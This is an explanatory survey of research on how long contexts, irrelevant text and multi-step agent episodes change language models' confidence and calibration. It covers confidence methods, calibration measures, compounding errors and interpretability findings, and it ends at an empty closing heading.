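# How long contexts, distractors and long agent episodes affect the calibration of language models

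## Confidence, calibration and load

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on the context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. Many applications need both an answer and the model's confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 800 of every 1,000 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

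Developers seldom publish the figure. The same two authors went through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration results. Academic work fills part of the gap, but it mostly tests short questions in an otherwise empty prompt, and deployed systems work under different conditions. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading what they return. By the time it has to judge its own answer, its context may hold a hundred thousand tokens of other material. Load means everything that surrounds the task in this way. It is an empirical question whether a model that is well calibrated without load stays so with it, and the answer depends a good deal on the type of confidence and the measure of calibration.

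### Ways to obtain confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompt the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. This verbal confidence takes a few extra tokens and can be requested from any model, including one behind a commercial interface, but it is only useful if the model produces a usable number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

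Token-probability measures skip the question and use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ a common score is the geometric mean

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid \text{context}, w_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. Perplexity is the inverse of this score. Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, $H_t = -\sum_w p_t(w)\log p_t(w)$, and grows as probability spreads over more candidate tokens. In the classification of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, these are single-pass, white-box methods: they need no extra answers, but they do need access to the probabilities, which not every provider exposes.

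Token scores depend on the text before the answer, which is a problem when testing the effect of load. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token scores looked better calibrated. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A test that adds load should therefore keep the instruction and answer format the same, or it will measure that effect too.

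The third way is to measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and taking the share of samples that give the most common answer. This needs no access to the model's internals, but five samples take five times as much compute, and there must be a way to decide when two answers agree. For free text, that often takes a second model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The method is harder still to use with agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) observes that sampling then means rerunning whole attempts, and that equivalence between two actions is hard to define.

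P(True) is a hybrid method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the word "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another hybrid, which averages the confidence digits the model could write, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the midpoint of its range, so 0.7 counts as 0.75 and 0.9 as 0.95, and a model split evenly between them scores 0.85.

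No confidence method is the best calibrated in every setting. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the calibration error was 6.4% with token probabilities, 19.8% with agreement, 22.0% with stated confidence and 22.9% with P(True). For Gemma 2 9B on science questions, it was 44.3% with agreement and about 15% with each of the other three. A finding about one method under load is weak evidence about the others until they are tested too.

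### The measures

Take $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A gap of zero can hide errors that cancel, such as too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against part of this. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights it by the bin's size:

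$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap, and the two are equal when confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and estimates from small samples are biased.

The Brier score does without bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

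Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by reporting the true probability. The score splits into three parts: one that measures miscalibration, one that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and one that depends only on overall accuracy.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

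$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change the value, and raw perplexity or entropy (with the sign flipped) can be used in place of a percentage. ECE and the Brier score, however, need scores that can be read as probabilities.

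### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 100 questions in a short prompt with a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%. Under load, it answers the same questions with a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model uses only two confidence values in each condition.

| Condition | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
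|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 91% | 70 | 60 | 85.7% |
| Short prompt | 71% | 30 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Under load | 95% | 65 | 45 | 69.2% |
| Under load | 75% | 35 | 15 | 42.9% |

The overconfidence gap grows from 5 points to 28. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, so ECE equals the gap in both conditions (0.05 and 0.28). The Brier score roughly doubles, from 0.155 to 0.304.

AUROC is 0.625 both in the short prompt and under load. In the short prompt, 60 of the 80 correct answers (75%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%) got the higher confidence value. Under load, the counts are 45 of 60 and 20 of 40, which give the same percentages. The model therefore separates correct from wrong answers equally well in both conditions, but each confidence value corresponds to a lower accuracy under load. Mean confidence and accuracy alone can't show whether AUROC changed, because it could have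 risen or fallen with the same averages if the confidence values had been distributed differently between correct and wrong answers.

Lost accuracy accounts for 20 of the 23 points by which the gap widened, and higher confidence for only 3. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out the case where confidence is constant. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and its accuracy $a$ is lower, then ECE is $q - a$, which worsens whenever accuracy drops, even if the model assigns confidence exactly as before. They are concerned with comparing different models, but the algebra also applies to one model with and without load.

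### Three failures under one name

"Calibration gets worse" can therefore describe quite different changes, which harm different decisions, mainly whether to answer, when to hand the case to a person and when to try again.

In most of the worked example, accuracy falls but confidence does not fall with it, which makes fixed confidence thresholds unreliable. The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows why. A correct answer earns $1 - \tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining scores zero, so answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.85, answering is slightly better than abstaining for the high-confidence group in the short prompt, which is right 85.7% of the time. Under load, the same group reports 95% confidence but is right 69.2% of the time, and loses about 0.16 points per answer. A rule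 that sends every answer below 80% confidence to a person lets through 10 wrong answers in the short prompt and 20 under load. Retries happen too rarely for the same reason. Anyone with labelled results from the loaded condition can remove the calibration error by replacing the two confidence values with 69% and 43%.

Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. If confidence rises by nine points on every answer in the short prompt, the lower group moves from 71% to 80%. The rule that sends answers below 80% to a person now sends none, so ten wrong answers go out without review. An operator who tracks only the number of handovers might mistake this for an improvement. AUROC is again unchanged, and ECE changes as it would if accuracy had fallen, so confidence and accuracy need to be reported separately.

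Losing the separation between right and wrong answers is the worst failure for choosing among cases. Suppose that under load the model gave 60% to all 100 answers. Its gap and ECE would be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.24, better than the 0.304 in the example, but its AUROC would be 0.5. An operator could estimate how many cases need a person, but not which ones. Retries would fall on good and bad attempts alike, and choosing the most confident of several attempts would be random. Rescaling cannot help, because changes that preserve the order of the scores leave AUROC unchanged. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relies on this property when it compares stated confidence (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60) with token confidence (0.63 to 0.75). The token scores also had lower ECE, but they had been recalibrated first, so the difference in AUROC is more informative.

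A model with worse calibration can still be better at deferral. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tests three sizes of a model built for decisions, and the largest had the highest ECE. With the least confident 20% of hard cases set aside, it also had the highest accuracy, at 94.7%, compared with 93.2% and 92.5% for the smaller two.

### What load consists of

Load has four parts: the number of tokens in the context, the distractors, the number of tools available, and the earlier turns of conversation or steps of work. Distractors are material that does not help with the task, whether unrelated, on topic but useless, or misleading. An experimenter can vary each of the four parts separately, but in a working agent they tend to increase together.

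Every tool needs a description, which takes up space in the context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation starts. Each step then adds the model's action and the tool's output. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers working with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The context grew at 99.6% of steps in Claude Code and 96.6% in Codex, and the median step carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier material. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found similar growth in production records from Microsoft, where a research agent's median context went from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth model call, although half of all sessions were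 over by about the thirteenth.

Distractors accumulate as an agent takes more steps. Anthropic describes an agent that must find out who overspent a travel budget. With the ordinary method, more than 2,000 expense lines enter the context, although the answer is only two or three names. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) follows one long production session in which instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the input at the first step, while the accumulated history later reached 84.3%. At step 261, the model processed 166,721 tokens to write 151. Some of that history was useful, but token counts cannot distinguish it from the rest.

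Some engineering techniques weaken the link. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, and Zhu and colleagues saw it in 9.7% of sessions. Tool search loads a tool's description only when the agent looks for it. Anthropic turns it on by default, so an agent may have hundreds of tools available but only a handful in its context. Even so, if confidence drifts over a long session, we can't tell from that record alone which part of load is responsible. Hard tasks also take more steps, so some of the drift may come from task difficulty instead of load.

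### Confidence in a step and in an episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or state. An agent's confidence can refer to its current step (is this the right file to open?) or to the whole episode (will this attempt succeed?). An agent that is well calibrated about steps is not necessarily well calibrated about episodes.

Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. An agent takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and it reports 50% on both, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25% for the episode. But suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the episode succeeds half the time. If the first needs heads and the second needs tails, it never succeeds. If the first step succeeds at rate $u$, the second at rate $v$, and their outcomes have correlation $r$, the chance that both succeed is

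$$uv + r\,\sqrt{u\,v\,(1-u)(1-v)}$$

and the step confidences alone contain no information about $r$. Length matters even without correlation: at 95% per step, with no way to repair a mistake, twenty steps all succeed only 36% of the time. Real agents do often repair mistakes, which breaks the simple product in the other direction.

An agent's confidence at its last step is also an unreliable guide to whether its result is correct. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that a wrong choice of tool early on can leave an agent highly confident in a completely wrong result, because the later steps follow sensibly from the error. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, confidence computed from the last step's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.42.

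Deciding when to step in during an episode calls for an estimate of the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. Even a calibrated estimate is not enough, because the decision also depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. Untrained models' estimates may also carry little information about whether the attempt will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter agent at every step for its confidence that the episode would succeed, and measured AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, where 0.5 is chance level. These low scores may partly reflect the model's failure to state its confidence. In a reward comparison on the simulated shopping site, the untrained model gave its confidence in the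 required format in only 8% of samples, and the scoring replaced each missing number with a neutral 50%.

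## Why load could spoil confidence: theory and studies of model internals

Since calibrated step confidence need not be calibrated for the whole episode, longer episodes can produce overconfidence on their own. If an agent correctly reports 98% confidence at each of 50 independent steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

An operator who takes the 98% as confidence in the final result is overconfident by 62 points. Over five steps, the same mistake would make them overconfident by only about 8 points, so the gap can grow with the number of steps even if the model gets no worse.

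### Compounding and recovery

The calculation assumes that earlier steps don't change the chance of success at the current one, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version, in which an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length. He offered this as a baseline from which to measure departures. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later fits suggested that the failure rate declines as a task goes on, and Ord changed his mind. The same paper explains that those fits can't settle the question because they compare different tasks. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs that survive are mostly on easy ones, and the overall failure rate falls even if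 it is constant within every task. Distinguishing this effect from a real decline within tasks requires repeated runs of the same task.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests whether multiplying the pass rates of single segments predicts how often agents complete a whole chain. Its tasks are workflows of dependent calls to software services, tested first one segment at a time and then in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Using the segment rate as confidence in the whole chain would overestimate success by 22 points, while multiplying would underestimate it by 38. The product is too low partly because the grading checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so a run can pass despite an error in the middle. The paper suggests genuine competence as the other cause.

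Errors also tend to cluster. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analysed, a step was wrong 8.9% of the time after an error and 3.1% after a correct step. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs without errors, so multiplying the per-step success rates underestimates the share of error-free runs.

An agent's ability to recover from errors can greatly affect how a long run turns out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Under its illustrative rates, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers, 22% of runs are clean after 50 steps. If it has a 30% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, 76% are. Both agents have the same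 97% chance of getting through a clean step without an error, so accurate confidence about that step would be the same for both.

It is less clear how often real agents recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents on long tasks don't make more mistakes than on short ones, but rarely catch or reverse an early one. However, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Recovery may well be easier in those runs than in others, though. Complete recovery was also associated with a higher rate of finished tasks, while partial recovery did about as well as none.

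An agent can also copy its earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures come from reading failure descriptions manually, and the paper warns that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

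### Token probabilities as the output grows

Compounding leaves the model's probabilities alone. Those probabilities can themselves drift as a model reads more and more of its own output, which is the subject of entropy calibration. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages at each position $t$:

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y_t \mid \hat Y_{<t})\right], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(Y_t \mid Y_{<t})\right]$$

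Here $\hat p$ is the model, $\hat Y$ is text it wrote and $Y$ is text people wrote. The entropy $H_t$ measures how unlikely the model rates the next token in its own text, and the log loss $L_t$ measures the same for human text. The model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal over the whole text. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is underconfident and its text drifts towards incoherence, while if entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

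A model's log loss stays flat or falls slightly with position in human text, but its entropy rises with position in text it generates itself. The usual explanation is that the model is trained to predict the next token of human-written text, whereas in use it continues from its own slightly wrong output. Eventually it picks a token it hardly saw in training, which makes the context unfamiliar and spreads out its next predictions further.

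Scaling up models and their training data appears to reduce this problem only slowly, especially for prose. In a simplified setting, the chance of producing a token that appeared only once in training shrinks with the number of training examples $m$ as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $\alpha$ describes how quickly token frequencies fall off from common to rare. For ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent about −0.33. Measured exponents were close to these predictions. When four model families with up to about 70 billion parameters continued passages for up to 1,024 tokens, calibration error scaled with an exponent of around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would require ten billion times as much data.

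These base models drift towards underconfidence, so the drift is not evidence that long contexts cause overconfidence. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowers entropy but raises log loss, and Cao and colleagues find that the largest tuned models have entropy that is too low. The size of that effect differs between model families. The theory also concerns text that the model wrote itself, whereas much of an agent's context comes from tools, and it measures fit to human text, not correctness.

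*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests models on six tasks that each have exactly one right output, such as multiplying matrices or replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A program can mark each matrix entry or letter right or wrong, so the results don't depend on a second model's judgement. Across more than 50 models, accuracy was higher early in an output than later. With the mean token probability of each entry or letter as the confidence measure, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfidence is more likely because accuracy fell.

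Recalibration reversed the upward trend in ECE. The method sorts raw scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin, measured on separate examples. ECE then started high, dropped quickly and stayed much lower for most of the output. A plausible reason for the high start is that the mapping ignores position, so it gives the opening units an accuracy averaged over the whole output, which is too low for them. The original rise in ECE comes partly from how raw probabilities translate into percentages, and labelled data can fix much of that. However, binning also reduced AUROC.

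Later units come after more text and also after more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Amit and colleagues edited partial outputs in the DNA task, where changing one letter doesn't alter the right answer for the next. Corrupting correct letters lowered the accuracy of the next letter at least twice as much as fixing wrong letters raised it. The share of errors in the whole output had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. After adjustment for earlier errors, accuracy fell by 43 points as outputs grew longer, with 95% of the drop in about the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded, and it does level off, but the drop is large. They didn't randomise length, so this result is only an association.

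Token confidence poorly predicted which units were wrong. Within a single output, AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. Training a model to reason before it answers improved its accuracy, which in turn improved ECE, but made AUROC worse.

### What a stated confidence reads out

Load can change a model's stated confidence, such as "80%", only by changing something that number depends on. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model forms its confidence estimate. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and altered its activations, the internal numbers a model computes at each token. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for confidence.

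The estimate formed at the line break, before anything in the text showed that a rating would follow. Moving the activations at that position from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. In a short version of the prompt, the researchers also stopped the position that produces the number from reading parts of the earlier text. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. So the model mostly retrieves a stored estimate rather than evaluating the answer again when asked for a rating. Token probabilities explained about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for activations at the line break, so the estimate is more than a summary of those probabilities.

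When a longer prompt put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the rating, cutting the direct link between them had no visible effect, probably because the information travelled through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, the information was also spread across the reasoning. Longer contexts may therefore give the estimate more routes to the output, but these experiments didn't test whether the estimate survives thousands of tokens of tool output.

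In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a bleaker account of what a model's stated confidence reflects. They took confidently wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters, replaced each with the correct answer, and traced which internal components changed the stated confidence. A small set in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the change. Removing its 3,000 strongest connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high over low ratings.

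A control experiment shows that those components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, rather than whether it is correct. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer ("politician"), a synonym of the right answer ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Averaged over many such questions, these replacements lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68 units respectively, so the right answer lowered it about as much as the plausible wrong answer or the unrelated phrase did.

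However, Zhao and colleagues ran this control on one model and one dataset, using selected cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In cases where it raised confidence, the most important components were entirely different. The experiment explains a common kind of overconfidence but doesn't show that stated confidence is always unrelated to correctness. In the work of Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, so they did carry information about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities account for, then tests whether the remainder is a better predictor of correct answers or of the model's later decisions to abstain.

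Kim and Kang's supplied-answer tests help to reconcile these findings. The tests placed an answer in the model's reply and had the model write only the probability. On average, a correct answer got 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Wording had a larger effect, with the standard form of a correct answer getting 11.4 points more than an accepted alternative. Models gave absurd answers an average confidence of only 18%. Yet when the same models rated their own answers across many questions, AUROC averaged 0.70. The most natural explanation is that stated confidence distinguishes easy questions from hard ones reasonably well, but barely distinguishes a right answer from a plausible wrong answer to the same question.

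If a model's confidence mostly reflects how easy a question looks, it will hardly change when a misleading passage leads the model away from an answer it knows to a plausible alternative. This is an inference from short questions and models of mostly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Kim and Kang didn't test long answers or conversations with several turns.

A model's activations may hold a better confidence estimate than the one it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) predicted both accuracy and stated confidence from the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, but the two predictions used nearly unrelated directions (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a classifier on a forecasting model's activations and got an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated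 confidence. AUROC was about 0.76 for both, so the classifier's gain on those questions came mainly from rescaling the confidence values, which ordinary recalibration might also have done.

### Reading an agent's success from its activations

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) extended this approach from single answers to whole episodes. It tested three open coding models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on shell commands, database queries and Python functions. One method summarised how the activations changed from step to step. The other trained a simple classifier on the average of the activations at the end of each action to predict whether the episode had succeeded. The study compared both methods with recalibrated token probabilities and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that uses the pattern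 of token probabilities over an episode.

One of the two activation methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task. For the largest model on database queries, AUROC was 0.842 with the action classifier, 0.743 with the pattern of token probabilities and 0.624 with recalibrated token probabilities alone. However, recalibrated token probabilities had the lowest ECE in four of the nine combinations. In one of those four, ECE was 0.002 and AUROC was 0.520, and giving every episode roughly the average success rate would produce similar scores.

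The study didn't vary load. Every episode ended after at most ten turns, and no condition added irrelevant text, extra tools or a longer history. It also didn't include stated confidence. It therefore shows that activations contain information about success in short episodes, but not that this information lasts as load grows, or that a classifier trained on short episodes would work on long ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so AUROC compares attempts at different tasks, and some of the classifier's score could come from recognising easy tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same problem with another result, in which discrimination between runs of the same task was near chance early on.

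### Which accounts predict an effect of load

The firmest prediction, though a narrow one, comes from the way errors compound across steps. If someone treats an agent's confidence in a single step as its confidence in the whole episode, overconfidence should grow with the number of necessary steps, at a rate that depends on how well the agent recovers from errors. This prediction doesn't cover an agent that estimates its chance of finishing the whole task and allows for the steps ahead.

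The work on long outputs predicts that accuracy will fall as a model builds on its own mistakes. This harms calibration only if confidence doesn't fall too, and raw token probabilities seem not to have fallen. The work on entropy calibration predicts drift as the model's own text gets longer, but in opposite directions for base models and the largest tuned ones. It doesn't predict what happens when a prompt is full of search results.

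The studies of stated confidence show only that load could harm calibration. In them, stated confidence depends heavily on the chosen answer and weakly on whether that answer beats its rivals, so accuracy could fall while confidence stays the same. But a model might still lower its confidence whenever the context looks long or messy. Several other mechanisms could also harm calibration. Models may check their reasoning less when other text surrounds a question, as *Reasoning Shift* (2026) suggests. Search tools may rarely indicate that nothing relevant exists, and agents may switch between approaches partway through an episode.

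These accounts also don't settle whether load lowers AUROC. If load mainly causes errors on questions that were already hard, the model will have low confidence in the new wrong answers, and AUROC could stay about the same. If load causes errors on questions that look easy, the model will have high confidence in those answers, and AUROC should fall along with calibration. Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving the model the same questions with and without load, then checking how confident it was without load on the questions it gets wrong only under load.

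## Unrelated text and longer inputs

Theory and studies of model internals do not settle whether confidence falls along with accuracy when unrelated text fills the prompt. The most direct test is *Reasoning Shift*, in which Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave reasoning models the same problems with and without irrelevant material. They measured how the added material changed the models' reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before it answers. For one model, they also recorded stated confidence.

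### Less checking after unrelated text

The study had four conditions. In the baseline, the model received a single problem with a standard instruction. The long-input condition put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem and labelled them as old data. The subtask condition put two independent problems in one message. In the multi-turn condition, the model had already answered a different problem in the same conversation. The researchers chose Shakespeare because a model can easily recognise it as irrelevant, so the test excludes the difficulty that deliberately misleading passages can add.

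Five models attempted 400 olympiad mathematics problems and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Their reasoning traces were shorter than the baseline in 29 of 30 comparisons, but the accompanying loss of accuracy varied widely. The largest reduction in length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the science questions in the multi-turn condition, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. With Shakespeare in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b's traces on the same questions were 66% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each in the baseline and long-input conditions, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems.

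On MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, a few hundred unrelated tokens cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer inputs cut it by about half. The topic of the added text made little difference. When olympiad lemmas and proofs replaced Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b's score on the olympiad problems fell from 64.0% to 63.5%, and its traces became slightly shorter.

Most of the reasoning lost is checking. When a passage of Shakespeare preceded the MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter.

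The researchers then asked whether the surrounding text caused this directly, or whether the model had written different reasoning that needed less checking. They took nearly finished traces, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write the next 64 tokens with different amounts of unrelated text in the prompt. Within those 64 tokens, 21% of the traces finished with no unrelated text, 26% with 128 unrelated tokens, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a recheck became rarer, with "but" appearing in 20% of continuations instead of 46%. The reasoning before the cut was the same in each case, so the difference came from the surrounding text.

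This result doesn't hold equally for other models. For Gemma 4 31B, 35.0% of baseline traces finished without added text and 35.5% with Shakespeare, while an earlier problem in the conversation raised the figure to 56.8%. Gemma's full traces were still about a third shorter after Shakespeare, so a greater tendency to stop near the end can't fully explain the shortening in that model.

### The same reasoning, rated in different surroundings

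The confidence test uses the same idea of holding the reasoning fixed:

1. Qwen3-32B solves the MATH-500 problems in the baseline, long-input and multi-turn conditions, and the researchers keep its traces.
2. They remove the last 64 tokens of each trace, so that the solution is nearly complete but the model can still continue.
3. They put the trace into a new prompt with no added text, 128 unrelated tokens, 16,000 unrelated tokens or an earlier conversation.
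4. They insert a sentence into the reasoning in which the model starts to estimate its confidence in the partial solution. The model picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).
5. They count how often it picks the top class.

| Added text during the rating | Baseline traces | Long-input traces | Multi-turn traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 41.2% | 46.8% |
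| 128 unrelated tokens | 68.0% | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| 16,000 unrelated tokens | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| An earlier conversation | 78.4% | 64.4% | 70.5% |

The model gave the top rating to 62.0% of baseline traces without added text and to 90.4% with 16,000 unrelated tokens. Those tokens have no bearing on the mathematics, so they give the model no reason to be more confident. When the model rated only the first half of each trace, the share of baseline traces with the top rating also rose, from 38.0% to 57.8%.

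The first row also shows that, without added text, the model gave the top rating to 41.2% of the traces it had written after Shakespeare, compared with 62.0% of the baseline traces. The lower ratings may be justified, since the traces written after Shakespeare contain fewer checks. With 16,000 unrelated tokens in the prompt, the difference shrank from 21 points to 5. So besides raising the ratings, the added text may make them less sensitive to the quality of the reasoning, though the study doesn't test this by comparing ratings of correct and incorrect answers.

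The shift in probability is smaller than it looks in the table. Qwen3-32B nearly always chose one of the top two classes. If these are counted as 85% and 95%, the midpoints of their ranges, mean confidence in the baseline traces rises only from about 91% to 94%. In another version, the model gave a number from 0 to 99 and usually chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which changes the mean by less than a tenth of a point. The shift matters more when a decision depends on the boundary between two ratings. A rule that sends every solution rated below "Almost certain" to a person would send 38% of the baseline traces when no text is added, but fewer than 10% when 16,000 unrelated tokens are added.

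The test measures a shift in confidence, not ECE. The researchers say they did no calibration, and they don't report how often answers with each rating were correct. If the model solved 97% of these problems, a rise in mean confidence from 91% to 94% would improve its calibration. The test also covers only one set of mathematics problems and one model, Qwen3-32B, which is not among the five models in the main comparison. The science questions and olympiad problems have no confidence ratings.

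Shorter traces could also mislead a monitor that doesn't use the model's stated confidence. *U-Space* (2026) found that trace length alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.686, close to some purpose-built uncertainty measures. Controlling for length reduced this AUROC to 0.524. A monitor that treats short reasoning as a sign of an easy problem would probably give higher confidence estimates whenever unrelated text shortened the trace, even if the problem was no easier.

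### Attempts to restore the checking

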